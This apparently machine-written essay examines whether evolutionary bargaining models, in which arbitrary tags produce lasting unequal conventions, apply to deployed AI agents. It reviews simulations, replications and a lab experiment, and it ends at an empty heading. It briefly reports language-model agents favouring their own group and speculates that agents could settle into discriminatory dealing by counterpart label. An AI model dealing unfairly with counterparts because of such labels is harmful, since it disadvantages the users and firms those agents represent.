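# Do Evolutionary Bargaining Models of Tag-Based Inequality Apply to Engineered AI Agents?

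## How a bargaining model turns meaningless tags into classes

Evolutionary bargaining models describe how members of a population that repeatedly divide resources come to share expectations about who gets how much. In one of these models, agents that are identical except for a meaningless visible tag, such as a colour, can settle into a pattern where agents of one colour take most of every resource they divide with agents of the other. Does that result apply to AI agents, which companies design, deploy and retrain, or does it depend on an incidental modelling choice?

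In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) asked how lasting differences in what people receive could develop in a population that starts with no norms or classes. They had in mind customs such as leaving the family property to the eldest son, or paying women less than men for the same job. They wanted to know whether ordinary bargaining among equals could produce such customs, without denying that coercion can too. The Brookings Institution issued the work as a working paper, and it was published the following year in the collection *Social Dynamics* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2001).

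### The Nash demand game

The model is based on the Nash demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, each gets a fixed payoff called the disagreement point, which Axtell and colleagues set at zero. They also limit demands to 30, 50 or 70 percent of the pie. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

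| | Opponent demands 30 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Demand 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three of the nine cells are Nash equilibria: 30 against 70, 50 against 50, and 70 against 30. In each, neither player could do better by changing only its own demand. In the unequal splits, if the player demanding 30 raises its demand to 50, it gets nothing because the demands now total 120. If the player demanding 70 lowers its demand to 50, it gets 50 instead of 70. All three equilibria use up the whole pie, so they are equally efficient.

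Restricting the game to three demands keeps the mathematics manageable and changes little of substance. O'Connor (2022) points out in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that if players can demand any percentage, every pair of demands that adds up to 100% is an equilibrium, so 60/40 and 90/10 are as stable as 50/50. O'Connor lists trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework among the situations the game can represent. In each, many divisions are possible, the parties rank them differently, and everyone ends up with little if both sides demand too much.

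Axtell and colleagues studied how a population might arrive at one equilibrium or another. They were unconvinced by theories about which equilibrium rational players ought to choose.

### Random partners and short memories

The population consists of N agents, each a small program. Each period contains N/2 matches. For each match, the simulation draws two agents at random from the whole population, and they play the game once. An agent therefore plays once per period on average, and in a large population it rarely meets the same partner twice in a row.

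Each agent keeps a list of the demands that its last m opponents made, where m is its memory length, and records nothing else. It cannot tell which individual made which demand, does not hear about other agents' dealings, and cannot talk to its partner before the game. It uses the list to predict the next opponent's demand. If six of its last ten opponents demanded 30, it assumes a 60 percent chance that the next one will.

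The agent then makes the demand with the highest expected payoff under that forecast. Game theorists call this rule myopic best reply, because the agent responds to past play and ignores how its choice will affect later play. With a small probability ε, the error rate, the agent instead picks one of the three demands at random. These random picks represent mistakes, experiments and anything else the model leaves out. A third of them match the best demand by chance, so an error rate of 0.2 produces visible deviations in about 13 percent of choices.

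The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and most of the model's behaviour follows from it. Write pL, pM and pH for the shares of remembered opponents who demanded 30, 50 and 70. Then:

- Demanding 30 pays 30 for certain, because 30 fits with every possible demand.
- Demanding 50 pays 50(1 − pH) on average, because only an opponent who demands 70 spoils the deal.
- Demanding 70 pays 70pL on average, because only an opponent who demands 30 leaves room for it.

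*New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues, 2011), a replication of the original work, gives the example of an agent that remembers the last five demands it met: 30, 30, 50, 70 and 30. Against these, demanding 30 would yield 30 on average, demanding 50 would yield 40, and demanding 70 would yield 42, so the agent demands 70. If another agent had instead met 70, 70, 50, 30 and 70, the same three demands would yield 30, 20 and 14, so it would demand 30. The two agents follow the same rule and are equally greedy, but by chance they have met different demands. If they meet each other, the first takes 70 and the second takes 30, and each adds to its memory a demand that favors making the same choice again.

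An agent that has never met a demand of 50 will never find it best to make one. With pM at zero, every remembered opponent demanded either 30 or 70, so 1 − pH equals pL. Demanding 50 then pays 50pL, and demanding 70 pays 70pL, which is more whenever pL is above zero. If pL is zero, both pay nothing, so demanding 30 is best because it always pays 30. The agent therefore demands 70 when more than three sevenths of its past opponents demanded 30, and 30 otherwise. Only random errors, its own or its partners', can bring back demands of 50.

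Demanding half does well once a modest number of others do so. It is the best reply when fewer than two fifths of remembered demands were 70 and remembered 50s number more than two fifths of remembered 30s. An agent that remembers equal numbers of the three demands expects 30 from demanding 30, about 33 from demanding 50 and about 23 from demanding 70, so it demands 50. The three demands have equal expected payoffs only when about 43 percent of remembered demands were 30, 17 percent were 50 and 40 percent were 70. A population that starts with evenly mixed memories therefore leans towards equal shares, whereas one that starts near that mixture can tip in any direction. Axtell and colleagues began their first illustrative run near it.

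### Why one population without tags shares equally

If all agents look alike, each agent has a single memory and a single reply for everyone it meets. A convention is a pattern that each agent does best to follow as long as it expects the others to follow it, so here it must be one demand that is the best reply to itself. Demands of 30 and 70 both fail this test because each is the best reply to the other. Only 50 is the best reply to itself, so the equity norm, in which everyone demands half, is the only convention the population can reach without tags.

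The unequal equilibria are still in the payoff table, but two agents that look the same cannot reach them. These equilibria require the players to do different things, and the agents have no way of agreeing who does what. O'Connor explains this in terms of symmetry, noting that equal demands form the only equilibrium in which both players behave identically.

The population can also fail to form any convention. Axtell and colleagues call this a fractious state: some agents demand 70, others demand 30, and hardly anyone demands 50 because, for the reason just given, nobody has cause to start. Without errors, the population balances when four sevenths of the demands are 70 and three sevenths are 30, because demanding 70 then yields an average of 70 × 3/7, or 30, the same as demanding 30. At that balance, the agents divide the whole pie in about half of all meetings. In a third, both demand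 70 and get nothing, and in the rest, both demand 30 and leave two fifths of the pie unclaimed. In the fractious run that Axtell and colleagues illustrate, which includes random errors, the average share was roughly a quarter of the pie, half of what agents get under the equity norm.

The fractious state is wasteful, but it has no classes. Individual agents move between high and low demands as their memories change, and no recognisable kind of agent does better than another.

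### What a tag adds

In the second version of the model, every agent carries a tag, dark or light. Dark and light agents are otherwise identical, with the same memory length, error rate, decision rule and disagreement point. The only change from the first version is that agents can see the tag and sort their experience by it. Each agent in effect keeps two memories, one of demands made by dark opponents and one of demands made by light opponents, and makes the best reply to the memory that matches its current opponent's tag. An agent with no experience of one colour picks its first demand against that colour at random.

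This bookkeeping lets a dark agent and a light agent coordinate on different demands. If dark agents always demand 70 from light agents and light agents always demand 30 from dark agents, every mixed pair divides its pie without waste. O'Connor (2025), in the lecture *Dynamics of Inequity*, calls tags a "symmetry breaker". The colours give two otherwise identical parties different roles, as a traffic light or a coin toss might, but unlike the coin toss they give the same agents the same role every time.

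Once the pattern is in place, it persists because each agent chooses the best reply to the demands it remembers. A light agent that remembers only demands of 70 from dark agents expects 30 if it demands 30 and nothing if it demands more, so it demands 30. A dark agent that remembers only demands of 30 from light agents expects to get whatever it demands, whether 30, 50 or 70, so it demands 70. Each group's demands therefore give the other group reason to repeat its own. This pattern is a discriminatory convention, in which agents with one tag demand the large share from agents with the other, who accept the small one.

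The unequal pattern also tolerates a fair amount of error. With 20 remembered partners, a dark agent keeps demanding 70 until six of the light agents in its memory have demanded 50. A light agent keeps demanding 30 until nine of the dark agents in its memory have demanded 30, or thirteen have demanded less than 70. At an error rate of 0.2, a memory of that length contains on average between one and two unexpected 50s from random picks.

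A light agent would gain little by resisting. By demanding 50, it gives up a sure 30 and adds only one entry to the memory of one dark agent, which it has a one-in-99 chance of meeting in its next game in a population of 100. Any benefit goes to whichever light agents meet that dark agent later. If all the light agents demanded 50 together, each dark agent would change its reply after six such meetings. They have no way to do this in the model, because they cannot confer and their decision rule considers only the current game.

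Such a pattern has to begin by chance. Suppose several light agents happen to meet a run of dark agents that demand 70, as in the reversed version of the example from Poza and colleagues. Those light agents start demanding 30 from dark partners. The dark agents that meet them record more 30s against the light tag, and some pass the threshold at which 70 becomes the best reply. More light agents then record demands of 70 from dark partners, including light agents with no unlucky history of their own. Without tags, the same feedback would undermine itself, because agents that had learned to demand 70 would keep meeting others that had learned the same thing. With tags, each colour learns only from how the other colour treats it, so light agents can learn to demand 30 while dark agents learn to demand 70.

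This reasoning does not depend on agents using best reply. O'Connor describes a version in which agents copy successful members of their own group, with the same three stable outcomes between the groups: equal shares, or a discriminatory convention favouring one group or the other. She reports similar results for other games in which the players must take different roles and one role is better, such as the hawk-dove game, where one side must back down, or a division of labour in which somebody has to do the less attractive job. In the lecture, she lists three preconditions for unfairness: categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning.

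### The tagged runs

Axtell and colleagues relied on simulation to find out whether a population actually reaches a discriminatory convention. The mathematics shows where the population ends up in the very long run, but they had to run the program to see how it gets there, since 100 agents with a memory of 20 can be in something like 10^954 different states.

The paper shows four runs with tags, each with 50 dark and 50 light agents, a memory length of 20 and an error rate of 0.2. The runs differ in their random starting memories and in the chance events that follow.

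| Period shown | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between dark and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | near equal shares | near equal shares | near equal shares |
| 150 | near equal shares | fractious | near equal shares |
| 225 | near equal shares | near equal shares | dark demand 70, light demand 30 |
| 260 | near equal shares | fractious | dark demand 70, light demand 30 |

In the run shown, classes have formed by period 225. Agents split the pie evenly with their own colour, but when the two colours meet, dark agents take more than twice what light agents take. The gap in overall income is smaller because half of all meetings are between agents of the same colour. Leaving errors aside, a dark agent averages about 60 percent of a pie per game and a light agent about 40 percent.

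Axtell and colleagues found the last run the most interesting. In it, the dark agents agree among themselves, while the light agents yield to the dark ones and fail to agree with each other. The dark agents still average about 60. The light agents get about 30 from dark partners and about the same from each other. They would gain from sharing equally with each other, and nothing the dark agents do prevents it, but they remember too few demands of 50 from one another for the compromise to look worthwhile.

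In both cases, every agent makes the best reply to its own experience except when it picks at random. No agent prefers its own colour or believes anything about the other colour beyond a tally of past demands. The model is a strong explanation because it does not rely on the usual causes, which are prejudice, unequal ability and unequal power.

A run of 225 periods is fairly long for an individual agent. With 50 matches in each period, the population plays 11,250 games, and a typical agent takes part in about 225 of them, roughly half with partners of the other colour. The membership of the population, the payoffs and the decision rule stay the same throughout.

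Axtell and colleagues show, however, that when memory is long enough, and the population is large enough relative to memory, equal sharing both between and within the groups is the only stochastically stable state. A state is stochastically stable if the population spends nearly all its time there in the very long run when errors are rare. Errors eventually dislodge any convention, but they dislodge equal sharing less readily than its rivals. Axtell and colleagues call the discriminatory states metastable, meaning that a population can leave them, though this may take an immensely long time.

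The model bears on three separate claims: that unequal conventions can exist, that they are likely to arise, and that they last. The first follows from the payoff table and the presence of tags, as the arithmetic above shows. Four selected runs are weak evidence for the second. They show that a population can reach a discriminatory convention from a random start, but Axtell and colleagues do not report how often this happens. When Poza and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 agents and a memory of 20, segregation never emerged. Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, changed the learning rule and likewise found that unequal states could persist but did not develop from unbiased starts. The original work supports the third claim better. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long classes take to dissolve because, they say, this happens very rarely, even in small populations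 with short memories, and is therefore hard to study systematically.

### From simulated agents to deployed ones

A deployed AI agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that acts for a user through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to do most of a task without supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change something in the world rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. An agent's behavior depends first on its weights, the numbers set by training. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agent memory, explains that continual retraining is costly, so most agents run with frozen weights and can adapt only through what enters the prompt, the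 context or a stored memory. They can still learn this way. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), frozen models succeeded more often at recurring tasks once they had a memory that turned past episodes into written rules, and one model could benefit from the memory another had built. Some companies do update the weights often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a process that retrains its model on users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. An agent in the bargaining model consists of a list of past demands and one rule for using it. A deployed agent also has a list of sorts, but how it uses that list depends on dispositions that a company has trained into it and can replace.

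Whether the model's result carries over to agents of this kind turns on four assumptions.

1. Agents meet at random. Chance draws each pair from the whole population, and no agent can refuse a partner, look for a better one or build up a relationship.
2. Tags are visible and arbitrary. Every agent can read every other agent's tag, no agent can hide or change its own, and the tag reveals nothing about ability, goals or the disagreement point.
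3. Learning is myopic. Agents reply to the frequencies of past demands, bring no idea of fairness to the table, and never make a demand for the sake of its effect on later games.
4. Play is long and repeated. The same agents face the same game hundreds of times, and nobody steps in to alter their memories or their decision rule.

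## The case that the result carries over to AI agents

The four assumptions describe the program that Axtell and colleagues wrote, and a program usually includes details that its result does not depend on. O'Connor, who has surveyed many variants of the model, lists only three preconditions in her lecture: agents fall into categories, their behaviour depends on those categories, and they learn to take actions that benefit them. Her list omits prejudice and unequal power, as the original model did. It also omits random matching, short memories and any particular way of learning, and it does not require the agents to be people. If these three conditions are enough, most of the differences between AI agents and the simulated ones matter little.

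O'Connor thinks the conditions are very hard to remove among humans. She told the magazine Nautilus that the process would stop if people no longer saw one another as members of social groups, but that expecting this may be hopeless. She therefore thinks a society has to keep working against inequity, because it is likely to come back after each reform.

### What an unrealistic model can show

A population of 100 agents with three possible demands and no language does not resemble any market in which AI agents are likely to trade. O'Connor (2017), in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity*, argues that this mismatch is harmless, and even a strength, when the model is used to show that inequality doesn't require a particular condition. For example, a single model in which unprejudiced agents form classes refutes the belief that lasting inequality between groups requires prejudice, even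 if no real society ever worked that way. The fewer realistic details the model has, the harder it is for a critic to attribute the result to one of them.

O'Connor thinks this use of models is especially important for inequity because people who study inequity usually want to end it and target its present causes. If an employer pays women less because its managers are prejudiced, replacing the managers removes that cause. But the model gives a reason to keep checking pay afterwards, since ordinary learning among people who notice gender could be enough to maintain the gap.

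An argument of this kind shows that a few common ingredients can produce a discriminatory convention, but not how often they do. O'Connor accepts this limit in Oxford University Press's *Using math to understand inequity*, where she writes that models can direct researchers to effects worth testing but cannot settle whether those effects actually occur. She goes further in her 2022 survey, concluding that unfairness is the outcome to expect, in part because real groups differ in power, size and information, and each of these differences makes unfairness more likely in the models. She is more guarded about groups that differ only in their tags, and reports that the two groups in the original model most often ended up sharing equally.

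Watkins and Smead (2020), reviewing O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, object that she moves between three kinds of explanation: how inequity could possibly arise, how it could plausibly arise, and how little is needed for it to arise. They don't dispute the first. They question the third in a variant of the model where a difference in group size is supposed to be enough to disadvantage the smaller group. With slightly different payoffs, the smaller group gains instead, so the disadvantage also depends on the payoffs.

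A similar doubt applies to the three conditions. The tagged agents in Weisbuch's version recognised categories, based their behaviour on them and learned from their profits, but classes did not develop when the agents started without bias. The three conditions make a discriminatory convention possible and can sustain an existing one, but whether one arises depends on other details, including the decision rule.

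### The result under other learning rules

A language model does not choose what to ask for by tallying the last 20 demands it met, so the case for transfer is stronger if the result also appears under other rules. The rule that evolutionary game theorists use most is the replicator dynamics, which they took over from biology. Each behaviour's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how well it does compared with the average:

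new share = old share × (its average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff)

O'Connor gives an example with a pie of 10 and demands of 4, 5 and 6. If 20 percent of the population demand 4, 50 percent demand 5 and 30 percent demand 6, the three groups earn 4, 3.5 and 1.2 on average, and the population average is 2.91. One step of the rule changes the three shares to about 27, 60 and 12 percent. The rule doesn't require agents to remember or forecast anything, and it fits any process in which they drop demands that do badly and imitate those that do well. In the version with two tagged groups, agents play against the other group and imitate only their own.

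Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, applied this rule to agents who have to produce the pie before dividing it. In the basic model, the agents don't produce the pie, so neither side deserves more of it. Adding production allows for a fair inequality, where whoever did more of the work takes more of the product.

The game has two stages. In the first, each agent chooses to shirk, work or toil, and keeps free time worth 6, 5 or 4 respectively. Their joint project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks and the other works. Otherwise it yields a product worth 10. In the second stage, each agent demands 4, 5 or 6 of the product, and both lose their share if the demands add up to more than 10. An agent's payoff is its free time plus its share. Two agents who both work and share equally get 10 each. An agent who shirks and then takes 6 gets 12,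 while a partner who toils and takes 4 gets 8.

Cochran and O'Connor ran the game in three forms. In the first, agents imitate successful members of their group and make the same demand whatever their partner contributed. In the second, agents still imitate, but their demand can depend on whether their partner is a shirker, a worker or a toiler. The third keeps these flexible demands but replaces imitation with best reply, in a population of 10 with a memory length of 10. The table shows how often each convention between the groups emerged.

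| Convention between the groups | Payoffs | Imitation, fixed demands | Imitation, flexible demands | Best reply, flexible demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, equal shares | 10, 10 | 20% | 31% | 34% |
| One shirks and takes less, the other toils and takes more | 10, 10 | 11% | 3% | 17% |
| Both work, unequal shares | 11, 9 | 17% | 4% | 23% |
| One shirks, the other toils, equal shares | 11, 9 | 33% | 46% | 22% |
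| One shirks and takes more, the other toils and takes less | 12, 8 | 19% | 6% | 4% |
| One group contains both lighter and heavier contributors, and the other rewards them accordingly | varies | – | 9% | – |

Only the first two rows and the last are equitable, meaning that reward matches contribution. With fixed demands, equitable conventions emerged in 31 percent of runs. Letting agents reward contribution raised that to about 44 percent, so inequity was still more common. Under best reply, equitable and inequitable outcomes were about equally common, and larger populations reached equal work for equal pay more often.

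The inequality depends on tags. In a single population without them, equal work for equal pay emerged 60 percent of the time, and even when some agents shirked and others toiled, all had the same average payoff. Cochran and O'Connor point out that past contribution could break the symmetry between two partners just as a tag does. Both signals work equally well for avoiding a failed deal, and the learning rule does not favor contribution, the fair one.

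These percentages are easy to overinterpret. Each imitation figure is the proportion of random starting mixes that led to a given convention, and Cochran and O'Connor say the way they drew those mixes is not special. The set of possible conventions also matters. With fixed demands, the game has nine equilibria, counting each unequal one twice because either group can get the larger share, and three of the nine are equitable. Picking one at random would give an equitable result 33 percent of the time, close to the 31 percent that emerged. The 31 percent may therefore reflect the number of unfair equilibria as much as anything about learning. The result does persist when the payoffs change. With fixed demands, the equitable share never rose above 44 percent at any of the payoff values Cochran and O'Connor tried.

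Support is weakest for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats whatever has worked well for it. This weakens the case because companies use reinforcement learning to train language models. Weisbuch's agents learn this way, and they formed no classes from unbiased starts. Each agent keeps a running score for each of its three possible demands, based on the profit that demand has brought, and chooses high-scoring demands more often. In *The emergence of social inequality*, Oliveira (2023) found that inequality did emerge among agents that learn by reinforcement, but in that model a class is a position in a network, and each agent makes the same demand of all its neighbours, so tags play no part.

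### Coloured cards in a laboratory

People are a more demanding test than another learning rule, because they can think ahead and already have ideas about fairness. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) reports an experiment with 640 subjects, mostly students at the University of Sydney, in 32 sessions of 16 to 26 people each. The subjects played the hawk-dove game 32 times for real money. Two hawks who met lost 2 Australian dollars each, two doves gained 1 each, and a hawk who met a dove gained 2 while the dove got nothing.

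In 24 of the sessions, an instructor shuffled a pack of red and blue cards in full view and had each player draw one. From then on, players saw each opponent's colour. A computer changed the pairs each round so that nobody met the same opponent twice in a row, and half the meetings were between different colours. After each round, the screen showed how reds and blues had behaved on average.

Sixteen of the colour sessions began with this game. In 15 of them a discriminatory convention formed, in which players of one colour played hawk against the other significantly more often than the reverse. Blue was favoured in nine sessions and red in six, as one would expect if the colours meant nothing. On average the pattern had settled by round 16, when a player had met only about eight opponents of the other colour. Players still often departed from it. Over all 32 rounds of those 15 sessions, players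 of the favoured colour chose hawk in 62 percent of their meetings with the other colour, and the others did so in 26 percent.

The same players then played 32 rounds of a second game, which added a cooperative option. Two players who both cooperated earned 3 dollars each, but a hawk who met a cooperator gained 4 dollars while the cooperator lost 1, so mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium. The old convention carried over, and in the last 11 rounds 81 percent of meetings between the two colours ended with one hawk and one dove. Players of the disadvantaged colour cooperated with each other in 90 percent of their meetings, compared with 4 percent for players of the advantaged colour. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis tentatively suggest that the convention had changed what each side felt entitled to.

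The order of the games mattered a great deal. The other eight colour sessions started with the game that included a cooperative option, and a discriminatory convention formed in only one of them during that game. When the plain hawk-dove game followed, a discriminatory convention formed in four.

That contrast limits what the experiment can show about the Nash demand game. In the hawk-dove game, two doves split their gains evenly, but either would do better by switching to hawk, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Players without colours have no efficient convention to settle on, and the colours give them one. In the Nash demand game, equal sharing is an equilibrium, so players can settle on it instead of a discriminatory convention. O'Connor notes that laboratory subjects who play that game almost always make fair demands, even when they might gain by asking for more. The Sydney players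 also knew more than the simulated agents do, since each saw the averages for both colours and did not have to rely on personal experience.

Even so, the result matters for AI agents because it does not depend on a mechanical decision rule. The players had to predict each opponent's move before choosing their own, and the disadvantaged players cooperated readily with anyone they expected to cooperate. People who could reason about others and valued fairness still adopted an arbitrary, unequal convention when it solved a coordination problem that no fair rule solved for them. A later bargaining experiment that O'Connor describes for Oxford University Press provides some further evidence. The smaller of two otherwise identical groups earned significantly less on average, although a difference in size is more than an arbitrary tag.

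### The three conditions in deployed agents

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI systems to interact often and adapt to one another, and they warn that researchers have paid too little attention to the risks. This premise is general, and no published work appears to apply the tagged bargaining model itself to deployed AI agents, so the argument has to draw on separate evidence for each of O'Connor's conditions.

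An agent that buys, books or negotiates may learn which company runs its counterpart, which model the counterpart uses, or whether the counterpart is human. Any of these could serve as a tag, provided that agents can read it reliably and their counterparts cannot easily change it. Nobody has to choose the tag in advance. Watkins and Smead simulated a population whose members could sort one another by a trait with two values or by an unrelated trait with three. The game required partners to take different roles, one with a higher payoff than the other. In all 1,000 runs the population ended up using one of the traits, and in 61 percent it used the one with three values, in which more pairs of partners differ.

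Tags spread in that simulation because they raised payoffs. Without them, the members averaged 0.75 per meeting, whereas a pair that used a tag to assign the roles averaged 2. In the Nash demand game, tags raise payoffs only in some populations. A population that already shares equally wastes nothing, so its members gain nothing by looking at tags. In a fractious population, members can expect about 30 whether they demand 30 or 70. If they used tags to decide which side demands 70, that side would get 70 in mixed meetings and the other would be no worse off.

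Language models do respond to group labels. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found that most of the models tested treated others according to arbitrary group names and what they had seen each group do. The outcome was in-group favoritism, however, rather than a discriminatory convention.

One condition is that agents learn to benefit themselves, but when an AI agent makes a deal, the gains go to the user or the company. The agent's benefit is therefore whatever is treated as success in its training or stored memory. How success is defined could affect the outcome. A demand of 30 is compatible with any demand the other side can make, so an agent rewarded by its developer for closing deals at any price would learn to demand 30. An agent rewarded for the price it obtains would learn to demand more from counterparts that give way.

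An agent that consults a stored memory of how counterparts with a given label behaved learns roughly as the agents in Axtell and colleagues' model do. Retraining a model on the sessions that went well is closer to the replicator dynamics, because successful behaviour becomes more common in the next version. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that shared conventions can also form among language models without retraining. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached a convention did so faster than the classical simulation of the same naming game.

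The imitation models assume that agents learn only from members of their own group, which fits AI agents better than people. People can imitate anyone they observe, but a company collects the experience of its own agents and sends updates to all of them and to none of its competitors' agents. If the tag is the company's name, agents learn only from others with the same tag. One update could then spread a habit of accepting 30 from a rival's agents through the whole group, and another could correct it.

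If the result carries over to AI agents, a company cannot rule out a discriminatory convention by checking its own agent for prejudice. In the model, the dark agent that demands 70 and the light agent that settles for 30 run the same program. The difference lies in what each has learned to expect from the other, so an auditor who tested either of them with an empty memory would find that it treats both colours alike. Similarly, O'Connor expects moral education and anti-bias training in human societies to achieve little against such a convention unless a significant number of people also change what they demand, because the disadvantaged already do as well as they can by accepting less.

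## The case that the result is an artifact of the model

Two attempts to rebuild the original model had trouble producing discriminatory conventions, and an auditor can find such a convention only if one forms. This raises the objection that the classes are an artifact of the model. "Artifact" can mean two different things here, and each requires different evidence.

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) divides a model's assumptions into core ones, which the modeller considers important to the model's purpose, and accessory ones, which the modeller adds only because the program would be incomplete without them. It defines an artifact as a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller believes makes no difference. Suppose a modeller places agents on a grid of square cells, thinking that any grid would do, and the main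 result disappears when someone tries hexagons. The result was an artifact of the squares. It was not an error, because the program did what its developer intended. Galán and colleagues add that an artifact stops being one when somebody discovers it, because the definition depends on what people believe.

The bargaining model's core assumptions are that agents see tags, remember how opponents with each tag behaved, and reply in their own interest. Its accessory assumptions include the possible demands (30, 50 and 70), how many opponents an agent remembers, what its memory contains at the start, and how it turns that memory into a demand. If classes appear only under particular accessory assumptions, they are an artifact in the strict sense.

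The other objection is that the core assumptions do not hold for the agents that companies build. This concerns validity, which Galán and colleagues use to mean how useful a model is for a given purpose. A result could hold under every change of grid, memory and payoff and still be irrelevant to AI agents.

### Rebuilding the original model

Galán and colleagues recommend detecting artifacts by building versions of a model that keep its core assumptions but vary the accessory ones, and trusting only the conclusions that no version contradicts. Poza and colleagues did this for the bargaining model. With the original 100 agents and memory length of 20, they never saw a discriminatory convention, and they contacted Axtell to confirm they were using the same decision rule. They saw some after cutting the population to ten agents of each colour, the memory length to five and the error rate to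 0.05, but judged the chances of any outcome other than equal sharing to be very low. Galán and colleagues also warn that a published result may occur only once in a thousand runs, which nobody will know unless the modeller runs the program many times. Axtell and colleagues published four tagged runs, which are too few to rule this out.

Some arithmetic suggests why the settings matter. Poza and colleagues filled the starting memories with random demands. If agents settle ties at random, one that remembers 20 demands has about a 70 percent chance of choosing 50 as its best reply. One that remembers only five has about a 48 percent chance, because a small sample is more often lopsided. With the longer memory, about seven agents in ten therefore begin by asking for half, so the population starts close to the equity norm.

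The decision rule mattered even more. Poza and colleagues replaced the original rule, which weighs everything an agent remembers, with a simpler one, in which the agent replies only to the most common demand in its memory. It demands 70 if that demand is 30, 50 if it is 50, and 30 if it is 70. In their example, where the memory is 30, 30, 50, 70 and 30, both rules select 70.

The rules differ when the memory is more evenly divided. Suppose that four of an agent's last ten opponents demanded 30, three demanded 50 and three demanded 70. The expected payoffs from demanding 30, 50 and 70 are 30, 35 and 28, so an agent using the original rule asks for 50. An agent using the new rule still asks for 70, because 30 is the most common demand in its memory. It ignores the other six demands, which make compromise attractive because each would have left an agent asking for 70 with nothing. Discriminatory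 conventions formed much more often under the new rule, and Poza and colleagues easily reproduced every pattern described by Axtell and colleagues.

So the frequency of classes depends heavily on a detail that the original work did not vary. By the definition above, any claim that classes are likely to arise from tags and learning alone is an artifact, or at least was one until Poza and colleagues revealed this dependence. But their change made classes more common, and they consider the new rule more realistic because people seldom compute average benefits. The replication therefore gives no reason to think that classes are rare in general, though it shows that nobody can say how common they are without knowing how the agents in question use their memories.

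Poza and colleagues tested two other accessory assumptions, but only in the population without tags, where they measured how long agents took to reach equal sharing. One was the size of the demands. They kept the middle demand at 50 and varied the low demand from 5 to 45, with the high demand always making up the rest of the pie. The timing changed considerably, but their article is inconsistent about the direction. According to one passage, a wider gap between the demands delays equal sharing. According to the conclusion, a higher low demand delays it, which means a narrower gap does. An earlier conference paper by Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares, *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, supports the conclusion's version. Its explanation is that agents have little incentive to risk asking for half the pie when the safe, low demand yields nearly as much.

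With tags, the size of the demands affects the two colours in opposite ways. In a discriminatory convention among agents that remember 20 opponents, we can measure this effect by counting how many surprising demands of 50 an agent must remember before 50 becomes its own best reply.

| Low and high demands | Light agent, used to the high demand | Dark agent, used to the low demand |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 17 | 4 |
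| 30 and 70 | 13 | 6 |
| 15 and 85 | 7 | 9 |

As the split becomes more unequal, the light agents have less to lose by resisting but the dark agents have more to lose by compromising, so no single rule about payoffs determines whether the convention is fragile or robust.

Axtell and colleagues gave every agent a full memory at the start. Poza and colleagues' other change was to let memories grow by one entry per match, beginning with a random first demand. Two thirds of those first demands were 30 or 70, which pushed the population towards the fractious state. The population took longer to reach equal sharing but eventually did.

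Starting memories may also explain why the replication failed to produce classes. Axtell and colleagues started their first run without tags near the mixture from which a population can tip in any direction. They describe the starts of their tagged runs only as random. If those runs also began near that mixture, they had a much better chance of tipping into inequality than runs that began with the evenly mixed memories Poza and colleagues used.

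### Learning from profit

Weisbuch changed more of the model at once. His agents do not remember what their opponents did. As Weisbuch sets it up, an agent updates its running scores for all three demands after every game:

new score = (1 − γ) × old score + profit just made with that demand

The two demands the agent did not make earn zero profit, so their scores only fade. The parameter γ sets how fast the agent forgets. The agent then picks its next demand with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β sets how closely its choices follow its scores. When β is zero, it is equally likely to pick any demand, and when β is large, it nearly always picks the one with the highest score.

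Suppose an agent has a score of 3 for each of its three demands, and γ is 0.05. It asks for half the pie and gets it, for a profit of 0.5. Its score for that demand rises to 3.35, and its scores for the other two fall to 2.85. The agent is now 2.7 times as likely to ask for half as to make either of the other demands if β is 2, and 1.2 times as likely if β is 0.4.

Weisbuch found a threshold near β = 0.57 for a population without tags and with γ at 0.05. Below about 0.3, agents never develop firm preferences. Between 0.3 and 0.57, they all develop a firm preference for demanding half. Above 0.57, other states are also stable, including one in which some agents always demand 70 and others always demand 30. The possible states depend only on the ratio of β to γ, so agents that forget faster need a higher β before unequal states can survive. A population that has settled on equal sharing stays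 there even if β then rises well past the threshold.

For the tagged version, Weisbuch used two groups of 100 agents and set β at 2, far above the threshold. He started one group with roughly equal scores every time and varied the starting scores of the other. The second group's starting scores decided the outcome. When its agents began with a leaning towards 70, they ended up always demanding 70 from the first group, whose agents learned to demand 30. This never happened when neither group began with a leaning. Weisbuch concludes that learning reinforces and preserves discrimination but does not create it. He points to wars and invasions, which have often left discrimination behind.

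Demanding 50 earns the most on average against evenly mixed demands, which is why random memories lead agents towards 50. For the same reason, agents that start without preferences tend to learn to share equally, whether they learn from their opponents' demands or from their own profits.

Weisbuch never saw the fractious state either, even when he looked for it. He suspects that it came from the original model's constant error rate. His own agents make fewer random choices as their preferences become stronger. If he is right, the fractious state is a better example of an artifact than the classes are, since Axtell and colleagues included random choices for variety and did not present them as the cause of disorder.

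### What remains after the rebuilding

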